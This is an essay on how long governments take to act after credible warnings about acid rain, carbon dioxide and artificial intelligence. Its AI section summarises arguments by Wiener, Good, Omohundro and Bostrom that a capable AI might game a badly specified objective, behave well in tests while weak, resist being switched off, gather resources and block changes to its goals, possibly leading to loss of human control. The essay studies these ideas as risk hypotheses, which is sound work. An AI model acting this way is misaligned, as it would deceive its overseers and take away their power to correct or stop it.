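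The cost was still in dispute. In 1977 an editorial in *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution. Erik Lykke of the Norwegian environment ministry replied that countries such as Britain should also count the damage that SO₂ did at home. A 1981 OECD study largely supported him. It found that the lost fish were worth little, but that the damage to buildings and materials cost about as much as cutting the emissions would.

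In November 1979 governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it as far as possible but set no numerical targets, much as they later did in Vienna for the ozone layer. The Helsinki Protocol, opened for signature on 8 July 1985, required countries that joined to cut their sulphur emissions to at least 30% below the 1980 level by 1993 (UNECE, 1985).

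A second protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own limit. Negotiators based these limits on the critical load, the largest amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without unacceptable change. A lake stays within its critical load if acid arrives more slowly than minerals from the surrounding land can neutralise it. The critical load can serve as a "stated safe level", and even the 1994 limits were not strict enough to reach it. The strictest loads proved too hard to meet, so the negotiators settled for closing 60% of the gap to the critical load in the worst-affected areas.

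| Warning date | Convention adopted, 1979 | Emissions peak, 1980 | Helsinki Protocol adopted, 1985 | Helsinki Protocol in force, 1987 | Second protocol adopted, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odén's article, 1967 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| OECD report, 1977 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 17 |

The matrix has no row for public salience, because the public became most concerned about a different harm. In the early 1980s the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series of articles on dying forests. Scientists offered at least three explanations but could prove none of them. The German government's environmental advisers told parliament in March 1983 that power stations should already have been removing SO₂ from their smoke, but warned that this might not save the trees. If officials justified the measure only by the forests and were wrong, they would lose credibility. Semb thinks the politicians had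 already decided by then. West Germany had joined the countries pushing for a 30% cut, probably more because of the forests than Odén's fish, although the evidence about the fish was much stronger.

### Why emissions fell before the protocol

Semb reports that by 2001 SO₂ emissions over northern Europe were less than half their 1980 maximum. Several of the causes he describes did not depend on any treaty. Oil companies had found that light, low-sulphur fuels earned them more than heavy fuel oil, and had begun rebuilding their refineries to remove up to 70% of the sulphur in crude oil. After the 1973 oil crisis, France switched its power stations to nuclear energy. Natural gas from Russia and the North Sea later replaced some coal and oil.

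Other causes raised emissions. Several countries replaced oil with coal after 1973. In East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, emissions increased tenfold between 1960 and 1985, by which time the three emitted more than all the other countries in north-western Europe combined. Their emissions fell later, partly because much of their heavy industry closed when communism collapsed, which was not a result of the Helsinki agreement.

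Emissions peaked in 1980, the protocol's baseline year, so countries could count five years of cuts that they had already made when they signed. By contrast, Auffhammer and colleagues argue that CFC producers raised their output before the Montreal Protocol to obtain a higher baseline.

### The comparison an action date needs

Someone who treats the Helsinki Protocol as the effective action is claiming that emissions would have been higher without it. The effect of an act in any year *t* is

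*effect(t) = emissions with the act(t) − emissions without the act(t)*,

and nobody can observe the second term. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from countries that did not take part. In the simplest version, called difference-in-differences, they subtract the change among those countries from the change among the participants. Suppose that emissions fall from 100 to 70 in the countries that ratify a treaty and from 100 to 80 in the countries that don't. The ratifying countries have cut their emissions by 30, but the estimated effect of the treaty is only 10, because the other 20 would have happened anyway.

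The estimate is right only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty, which is doubtful when countries choose whether to join. A government whose emissions are already falling risks nothing by promising a 30% cut, so the ratifying countries would show larger cuts than the others even if the treaty had no effect.

Economists have tried to solve this problem for the Helsinki Protocol for three decades, with conflicting results. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *Voluntary Cutbacks and Pretreaty Behavior*, modelled the sulphur cuts that European countries made between 1980 and 1985, before the protocol required any. They assumed, as in their work on CFCs, that each country considers only its own interests, but they also accounted for the sulphur that wind carries to its neighbours. Their related 1994 working paper, *A Tale of Two Collectives*, tested a model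 of this kind on 26 European countries and found that it predicted the sulphur cuts reasonably well. Self-interest can therefore explain the cuts, but a good fit doesn't show whether governments would have recognised that interest without the international research that preceded the treaty.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) compared countries that ratified the protocol with those that did not, using data for 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They corrected for the fact that countries chose whether to ratify. The ratifying countries had cut their emissions substantially, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

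Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared yearly percentage changes in emissions, rather than levels, across 30 countries from 1960 to 2002. To check that their method did not find effects where there were none, they also applied it to 1,000 randomly generated "placebo" protocols. They found that the real protocol reduced emissions by about 3% a year. Compounded over the eight years from 1985 to the 1993 deadline, that is about 22%, most of the cut the protocol required.

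According to Isaksen, they then gave each country its own long-term trend in the version they published in 2011, and found no significant effect. Isaksen repeated the analysis and concluded that the trends were the main reason. A trend line fitted to a country's whole record will follow any fall that the treaty causes, so the researcher attributes that fall to the trend.

Isaksen used a different method, synthetic control. She compared each ratifying country with a weighted average of countries that had not ratified, choosing the weights so that the average matched the country's emissions and other characteristics as closely as possible before the treaty. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two afterwards. Her data covered the world from 1970 to 2008, so she could include countries far from Europe, and she left out countries that the collapse of the Soviet bloc had disrupted.

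Isaksen's result depended on the start date. When she counted from 1980, emissions in the ratifying countries were 23% below those of their twins after five years and 22% below after ten, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The effect was small and statistically insignificant when she counted from 1987, the year the protocol came into force. She prefers 1980 because governments could have started cutting in expectation of a protocol, and because the 1979 convention had already made SO₂ its main target. In a footnote she gives the alternative explanation that countries with falling emissions were more inclined to ratify.

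That alternative is harder to dismiss than a footnote suggests, because the whole effect appeared between 1980 and 1985, and her table of ratifications shows that hardly any country ratified before 1986. She therefore sorted countries by a decision that nearly all of them made after the cuts she was measuring. Matching countries on their emissions before 1980 does not remove this problem, since a country might have started cutting in 1981 for domestic reasons and ratified in 1986 because it had almost reached the target. Her result is good evidence that the ratifying countries did something unusual in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that the protocol caused it.

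The convention could still have mattered. Semb believes that significant change became possible only when the issue reached the international level, and the joint research of the 1970s gave governments estimates of the damage emissions were doing in their own countries. But Britain also belonged to the convention, and it declined to join the protocol. Semb says that only Britain and Poland stayed out, while Aakvik and Tjøtta add Greece and Ireland. The difference matters because the countries that stayed out form the comparison group. The Helsinki Protocol is a sound date for a formal act, but it is poor evidence of when whatever cut the emissions took effect. The best-supported action date for acid rain is 1980, when the reduction began. This gives a lead time of 13 years from Odén's article, although what caused the reduction has not been established.

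### Carbon dioxide: which texts were warnings?

People have measured the lead time for carbon dioxide (CO₂) from starting years more than a century apart. The earliest candidates are experiments. In 1856 the American Eunice Foote put glass cylinders of different gases in the sun and found that the one containing CO₂ became the hottest. She remarked that an atmosphere of that gas would give the earth a high temperature. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall, working in London, began measuring how gases absorb radiant heat. He found that water vapour and CO₂ absorb it, while oxygen and nitrogen hardly do. Neither Foote nor Tyndall predicted that burning coal would change the climate, so their results gave a competent reader no reason for alarm.

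The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO₂ in the air would warm the earth by about five or six degrees Celsius. He knew that burning coal added CO₂, but he expected the change to be slow, and in a later book he wrote that people in cold countries would benefit. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British engineer, argued that the warming had begun and that burning fuel was partly responsible. He too thought the warming would do more good than harm.

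Arrhenius and Callendar both described the mechanism, and Callendar also had evidence, but a first hypothesis has to identify a harm, and neither man did so. A reader who accepted all of Arrhenius's argument would have had no reason to burn less coal. Both papers are therefore precursors, even though Arrhenius's was a better forecast of warming than many credible warnings have been of the dangers they described.

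In 1965 the US President's Science Advisory Committee told President Johnson that by 2000 the increase in CO₂ might be enough to change the climate noticeably, and that the changes could harm people. Of the usual candidates for the first credible warning, this is the earliest that described the change as potentially harmful. It came from a competent source and was supported by a known mechanism and by Charles Keeling's measurements, which had tracked the rise of CO₂ in the air for seven years. But the committee did not ask anyone to burn less fuel. The remedy it discussed was to reflect more sunlight, for instance by scattering bright particles over the oceans. So 1965 is a credible warning date for measuring the lead time to a serious research programme, but it is debatable for a treaty to cut emissions.

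The case for cuts became stronger in 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney reviewed the climate models. It estimated that doubling CO₂ would warm the earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and found no reason to think the effects would be negligible. In June 1988, during a hot and dry summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% sure the warming of recent years was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony is usually taken as the point when global warming became a prominent public issue in the United States.

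The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1990, is the obvious date for scientific consensus. Its scientists were certain that emissions would cause additional warming, but they were more cautious than Hansen about the warming so far, which they thought might be largely natural. Someone who requires official agreement that the damage has begun would therefore have to measure the lead time from a later date.

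### Four treaty dates and no global cut

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the richer countries accepted limits that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. The protocol did not come into force until 2005, the United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets under it. In Paris in 2015, almost every country agreed to set its own target and to keep warming "well below" 2°C.

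| Event taken as the start | Convention adopted, 1992 | Kyoto adopted, 1997 | Kyoto in force, 2005 | Paris adopted, 2015 | Global emissions peak, not before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foote, 1856 (physics) | 136 | 141 | 149 | 159 | at least 170 |
| Tyndall, 1859 (physics) | 133 | 138 | 146 | 156 | at least 167 |
| Arrhenius, 1896 (precursor) | 96 | 101 | 109 | 119 | at least 130 |
| Callendar, 1938 (precursor) | 54 | 59 | 67 | 77 | at least 88 |
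| President's advisers, 1965 | 27 | 32 | 40 | 50 | at least 61 |
| Charney report, 1979 | 13 | 18 | 26 | 36 | at least 47 |
| Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 27 | at least 38 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 25 | at least 36 |

Without the four rows that were not warnings, the lead times to a formal act run from two to 50 years. Governments adopted the climate convention two years after the first official assessment, as quickly as they adopted the acid rain convention after the OECD report. But northern Europe's sulphur emissions peaked a year after the acid rain convention, whereas CO₂ emissions have been rising for most of the 34 years since 1992.

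### Have emissions peaked?

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, publishes a yearly estimate of the world's CO₂ emissions. On 10 November 2026 it projected in the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that emissions from fossil fuels and cement would fall by 0.4% that year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. That would be the first annual fall since 2020, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

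It is too early to call this a peak. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a projected range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not have fallen at all. The scientists also revise their records, and this year they raised their estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because cement seems to reabsorb less CO₂ than they had thought. The projected fall is smaller, about 0.2 billion tonnes from the 38.4 billion that Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives for 2025. A revision could easily turn that fall into a rise if it changed 2025 and 2026 by different amounts, though not if it changed every year equally.

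People also release CO₂ by clearing forests and draining peat, and the scientists expect those emissions to rise in 2026 because of fires and drought in south-east Asia. Adding them to fossil emissions brings the projected total for 2026 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. The last column of the matrix uses this total, so the peak cannot be earlier than 2026 if the projection is right. Fossil emissions alone could have peaked in 2025, and using that date would shorten each minimum by a year.

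Fossil emissions have fallen several times before, and each time they later rose to new highs. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, lists falls of 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5% in the financial crisis and 5.7% in the pandemic, as well as dips during the two oil crises of the 1970s and early 1980s. If the first recorded fall counted as the action date, the 1965 warning would have a lead time of about ten years, even though an oil crisis caused that fall. CFC production also fell and then rose again before the Montreal Protocol.

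Much of the fall in 2026 has a similar cause. Emissions from oil are down 1.9% because war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal are up 0.6%. Gulf News reports that Corinne Le Quéré, one of the scientists, expects a rebound when the oil tensions end. Her colleague Glen Peters says in the Global Carbon Budget announcement that a one-year drop counts as a peak only if structural change caused it. This is the right test for an action date, but researchers can apply it only in retrospect. In 1981, for example, nobody could have been sure that European sulphur emissions had peaked the year before.

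Some structural change is visible, as solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing demand for energy would otherwise add. This figure compares actual emissions with what they would have been without these technologies. It doesn't show how much solar and wind capacity or how many electric vehicles people would have built without the Paris Agreement.

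The usual evidence for the Paris Agreement is a comparison of emissions before and after it. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) quotes a British organisation, the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, as saying that CO₂ emissions rose by roughly 18.4% in the decade before Paris and by 1.2% in the decade after it. The slowdown is real, but it looks smaller for fossil fuels alone, whose emissions grew by 0.9% a year over the past decade, or about 9% in total. Emissions from land use were about a fifth lower than in the previous decade, a fall that solar panels did not cause.

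Researchers also can't easily do for Paris what Isaksen did for Helsinki, because almost every country joined, leaving hardly any outsiders from which to build a synthetic twin. Falling prices for solar panels and slower growth in Chinese industry could explain some of the change, and the agreement could have contributed to the falling prices. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, observes that there is no definitive way to assess whether an international environmental regime is effective. Most of the imperfect methods can't be used either when nearly every country belongs to the agreement.

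### National peaks

Many countries do have their own action date. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while continuing to grow, compared with 22 in the decade before. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. If the reductions last, the lead time for these countries has ended, whichever warning it is measured from.

China matters most because it produces 32% of fossil emissions. According to an analysis by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, reported in Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point*, Chinese emissions have been flat or falling for 21 months and are just below the record of May 2024. If that record stands, China's lead time from the 1965 report is 59 years. The Global Carbon Budget projects a fall of 0.9% in 2026 but reports low growth in the two preceding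 years, which would put the peak in 2025. Both sets of figures are estimates, and a difference of a few tenths of a per cent is enough to change the peak year.

A peak in a country's emissions is a fair measure of what its government or economy has done, but a poor measure of whether the hazard is shrinking, because CO₂ mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms every country regardless of who emitted it. India's emissions, for example, are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026, offsetting somewhat under half of the cuts elsewhere.

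Even a global peak in emissions would only slow the growth of the hazard. The concentration of CO₂ in the air is about to reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its level before industrialisation, and will keep rising while emissions exceed what land and oceans absorb. Sufficient action is further away still, and its date depends on how much warming is considered safe. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes, less than four years' worth at the current rate. The equivalent figures are about 12 years for 1.7°C and 24 years for 2°C. According to Gulf News, the United Nations declared in September that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years. Sufficient action may never come if the limit is 1.5°C, though it could still come in time for 2°C.

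### Why averages leave out the slowest cases

We know only that the lead time from 1965 to a global peak in CO₂ emissions is at least 61 years. An average lead time across several hazards will be too short if it leaves out CO₂ and other cases without an action date, because those cases are mostly the slow ones.

Suppose three hazards have lead times of 10, 20 and 30 years, which average 20. Adding CO₂ at its minimum of 61 years raises the average to about 30 years, which is still too low because CO₂'s lead time will grow beyond 61.

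The bias arises even if slow and quick responses are equally common. Imagine that every year ends with two new warnings, one of which governments act on after exactly 10 years and the other after exactly 40. The true average is 25 years. Someone who takes stock at the end of year 60 will find action dates for 50 of the quick cases but only 20 of the slow ones, because the other 40 slow cases are still waiting. The average of the completed cases is

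*(50 × 10 + 20 × 40) / 70 ≈ 18.6 years*,

about a quarter too short. The bias is worst for recent hazards. By 2026 a warning given in 2010 can have a completed lead time of 16 years at most, so any collection of recent cases that have reached an action date will make governments look quick.

The median is safer than the average. In the example with CO₂, the four lead times in order are 10, 20, 30 and at least 61, and the median is 25 however long the last one becomes. If the open-ended case is a recent one, it is less obvious where it belongs in the order. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each completed lead time, one divides the number of hazards acted on, *d*, by the number still waiting just before, *n*. The share still waiting after *t* years is then the product

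*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …*

over all completed lead times up to *t*. Take five hazards with lead times of 5, 10, 15 and 30 years and one of at least 6. After 5 years, four-fifths are still waiting. The open-ended case then drops out of the count, so after 10 years the share is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and after 15 years it is 27%. The estimated median is 15 years. Ignoring the open-ended case would have given 12.5.

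The method assumes that hazards governments have not yet dealt with are otherwise like those of the same age that they have. This is doubtful for CO₂ because fossil fuels are harder to replace than aerosol propellants. The method also counts every open case as a delay. A warning about a hazard that does not exist will, and should, stay open for ever, so anyone calculating an average has to remove false alarms first. It may not yet be possible to identify the false alarms among recent warnings.

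## Artificial intelligence: was the first credible warning in 1965, 2014 or 2023?

Nobody can yet tell whether warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), like some other recent warnings, point to a real danger or are false alarms. People who measure how long the world has known about the danger start from different years. Some choose 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described machines that would design still better machines. Others choose 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, or 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction. Starting in 1965 instead of 2023 adds 58 years to any lead time.

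Like asbestos, AI can do several kinds of harm, and each has its own history. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the harms that could affect a whole society into six types, from damage that no one in particular caused to states' deliberate use of AI in war. The three dates concern only the danger that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves, perhaps permanently, and that everyone might die as a result. Other harms, such as unemployment or biased software, would need their own dates.

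### Butler, Turing and Wiener

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people were giving them a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

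Butler therefore thought that people should destroy every machine immediately. He added that if they found this impossible, it would prove they were already slaves, an argument that no evidence could count against. But he also expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need them for food, repairs and reproduction, and he thought people would probably be better off. His letter is a precursor, written in 1863, when a competent reader had only watches and steam engines to judge by. Critch and Russell place Butler with the playwright Karel Čapek, who wrote in 1920, among the fiction writers who first recognised the risk.

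The mathematician Alan Turing knew far more about the subject. Turing (1951) argued in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain. It would need at least a hundred times the storage of the computer at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. If a machine could think, he said, it might think better than people do. People might keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but they would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next millennium if it came at all.

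That year he also prepared *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) for a radio discussion programme. Here he went further and said he thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing had now stated the harm, but he gave only a sentence or two on how it would come about and called for no action. In the first talk he even recommended trying to build a thinking machine to find out how people think. His talks fall somewhere between a precursor and a first hypothesis.

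The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a much fuller account in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Because it works faster than they do, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. Being able to switch it off helps only if they learn in time that they should. He compared people in this situation to a patient with sound muscles who can't stand up because his nerves don't tell him what position his body is in.

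A machine also pursues the goal its owner gives it, which may not be what the owner meant. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His more serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its designers could train it only on war games, and if they scored the games badly, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

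Wiener also had evidence that a machine could surprise its maker, though not that it would do any damage. After 10 to 20 hours of training, programs that learned to play draughts could beat the people who had written them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these programs, published a rebuttal in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will and that only what people put into it can come out. Wiener had already rejected that view at the start of his article, because people may not know the consequences of what they put in.

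As with the other hazards, the credibility of Wiener's warning depends on the action it was supposed to justify. A competent reader in 1960 had good reason to keep learning machines away from nuclear weapons, which would have cost very little, and to fund research on how people could follow what fast machines were doing. Wiener himself wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, which is close to asking for that research. His article would not have justified stopping work on computers. So 1960 is a credible warning date in the same limited sense as 1965 is for carbon dioxide.

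### I. J. Good in 1959 and 1965

Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many people, including the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity*, trace the argument to this paper.

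The date of Good's paper is uncertain. Virginia Tech, Good's university, records a copyright of 1965, while others cite the paper as Good (1966). According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good based the paper on talks he first gave two years after IBM asked him to evaluate an early neural network in 1960, which would put the first talks in 1962. The four years between 1962 and 1966 make little difference to a lead time of half a century or more.

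Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument doesn't establish that. Let *A(0)* be the ability of the first such machine and *g₁*, *g₂* and so on the gain that each generation achieves over the last. After *n* generations, ability is

*A(n) = A(0) × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)*.

If each generation of machines is 10% more able than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, ability never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which nobody knew in 1965.

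His forecast was also too early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection on the website organism.earth. He gave an economic reason in reply to another computer pioneer, B. V. Bowden, who had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good argued that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent for about twice the cost.

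Someone who accepted everything in the 1965 paper would have tried to build an ultraintelligent machine sooner, because Good declared in the opening sentence that human survival depended on building one early. Barrat attributes this view to the period, when Good saw people facing nuclear weapons, pollution and war and thought that only better thinking could save them. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out both this condition and the opening sentence. The collection on organism.earth includes the opening sentence but omits the condition.

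The condition shows that Good saw the problem of control, but in this passage he didn't explain what would happen if the machine was not docile. Because he identified no harm there, the 1965 paper is a precursor, like Arrhenius's on global warming, and 1965 is a poor date from which to measure lead time.

Good had written a much clearer warning six years earlier. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) described the "explosion" that would follow once a machine could design a better one. Good wrote that it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In four sentences he identified a harm, a mechanism and a remedy. This is the first hypothesis in the sense used here, unless a technical report is too obscure to count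 as published. In that case, the first is Wiener's article, which appeared a year later.

Good later changed his mind about the 1965 paper. Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 to accept an award, in which he suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat found it among Good's papers after Good's death and published it in a book in 2013, so the warning took 15 years to reach the public.

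### Bostrom's book and its rivals

Several other people had published warnings before Bostrom's book. Critch and Russell list work on the danger from 2001 onwards, and two texts from 2008 have good claims to be the first credible warning of this century. In one of them, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) considered a system that can foresee the results of its actions and chooses those that serve its goals. He argued that such a system would try to improve itself, because an improvement would help it reach its goals from then on. By similar reasoning, it would resist being switched off, since it could achieve very little once it was off.

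This fills a gap in Wiener's argument, in which machines do damage until somebody notices. Omohundro's machines have a reason to prevent people from intervening, even if nobody has programmed them to protect themselves. Omohundro's argument works only for systems that plan ahead and pursue fairly stable goals, and in 2008 hardly any did so outside narrow tasks.

The other text was a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, in a book on global catastrophes. He warned readers not to assume that a superhuman machine would have human motives. Bostrom (2009) cited an earlier version of the chapter when he listed superintelligent machines among the inventions that might determine whether humanity has a future. So Bostrom had accepted someone else's warning five years before he published *Superintelligence*.

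Bostrom's 2014 book added an argument that other people could attack one step at a time. It argues that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it will usually have reason to survive, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal. While it is weak, it also has reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it is safe. If its abilities then grow quickly, it may become too powerful to correct before anyone sees the problem. This last step depends on the same unknown rate of improvement as Good's intelligence explosion, and much of the later dispute has been about it. Bostrom could not offer a misbehaving superintelligent machine as evidence because none existed.

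In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) stresses that the danger in arguments of this kind comes from a machine's indifference to people, not hatred of them. He says many critics missed this and attacked the plots of films instead. An American think tank called the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". Other critics had read the book and raised a more serious objection, that its ideas were implausible or out of touch with current research.

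It is also hard to separate the book's effect from that of other events that year. *Mocking AI Panic* reports that a few months before the book appeared, Hawking and three other scientists wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. One of the four was Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

People responded quickly, whatever had persuaded them. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. If the action in question is a modest research programme, 2014 is a sound date for a credible warning,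 but 2008 is nearly as good. A competent reader could have followed Omohundro's reasoning as soon as he published it, although there were more such readers by 2014.

### The two appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published a second open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the field's highest prize with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

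These two appeals give the best dates for public salience. Within about a week of the second, President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had agreed to work together on AI safety. Critch and Russell quote them as citing the warning from "the pioneers of artificial intelligence". China's leader, Xi Jinping, had already called for safe and controllable AI in 2018. European and American officials had published proposals in 2021 and 2022, but these focused mainly on people's safety and rights and on threats to democracy. Salience could therefore date from 2018 for the dangers of AI in general, but it dates from 2023 for extinction.

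The sentence of May 2023 is a weak warning on its own because it gives no mechanism or evidence. Bengio supplied an argument separately, in an essay on how rogue AIs might arise, but readers of the sentence had only the signatures to go by. Some suspected the executives who signed of advertising how powerful their products were. That may be true of some of them, but it can't explain why academics with nothing to sell also signed. Unlike Du Pont, which disputed the 1974 warning about CFCs, the heads of the AI companies signed this one.

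The evidence had also improved since 2014, but only for the claim that machines might match people at most intellectual work within a few decades. GPT-4 could write essays, pass professional examinations and produce working computer programs, so that claim was no longer eccentric. Whether people would then lose control of the machines was still a matter of reasoning rather than evidence. A reader who wanted some evidence before supporting expensive restrictions could fairly have waited until 2023, and one who wanted evidence of uncontrolled behaviour would have waited longer.

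### Do the experts agree?

The most widely cited evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, an American research project led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of the Asilomar conference. Its researchers have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences.

| Survey year | Respondents | Outcome whose probability they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those invited) | The long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
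| 2022 | 738 (17%) | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| 2023 | Part of the same sample | Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |

A median of 5% means at least half of the respondents thought the chance was 5% or more. In 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. But about two-thirds also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

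The last two rows of the table can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine, which suggests that respondents gave rough impressions, not calculated estimates.

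Most of the people whom AI Impacts invited did not answer. If a share *r* responds and a share *s* of those gives a certain answer, the true share among everyone invited lies between

*r × s* and *r × s + (1 − r)*.

Only 15% of those surveyed responded, and half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The share of everyone surveyed who held that view could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Either extreme is unlikely, because it would require all the nonrespondents to fall on the same side of the 10% threshold. But worried people may well have been more likely to reply.

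Several prominent researchers deny that the field agrees. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Bengio and Hinton, dismisses the fear of extinction. Andrew Ng, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Skeptics can also argue that writing papers about AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects, and that a low probability in a survey shows only that the respondent was unwilling to write zero. Critch and Russell report that Bengio and Ng together called in 2023 for a better account of the concrete risks, which suggests that experts had not yet agreed on one.

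Eden argued the opposite in 2016, saying that the attacks on Hawking and Musk had created a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. In his view, they largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive. But experts who agree on that can still disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

Official assessors have not settled the question either. In January 2025 about 100 experts, many nominated by governments, published the first International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. They reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The first IPCC report was much more definite about future warming.

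The date of scientific consensus depends on what the experts must agree on. As early as 2016, most respondents to the AI Impacts survey accepted that the chance of catastrophe was not negligible. Even this weak consensus could justify some precautions, by the reasoning Grace applied to Asilomar. If consensus requires most experts to think that people are likely to lose control of AI, or to agree on how that would happen, the surveys and the 2025 report contain no evidence of consensus.

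### Has anyone observed the harm?

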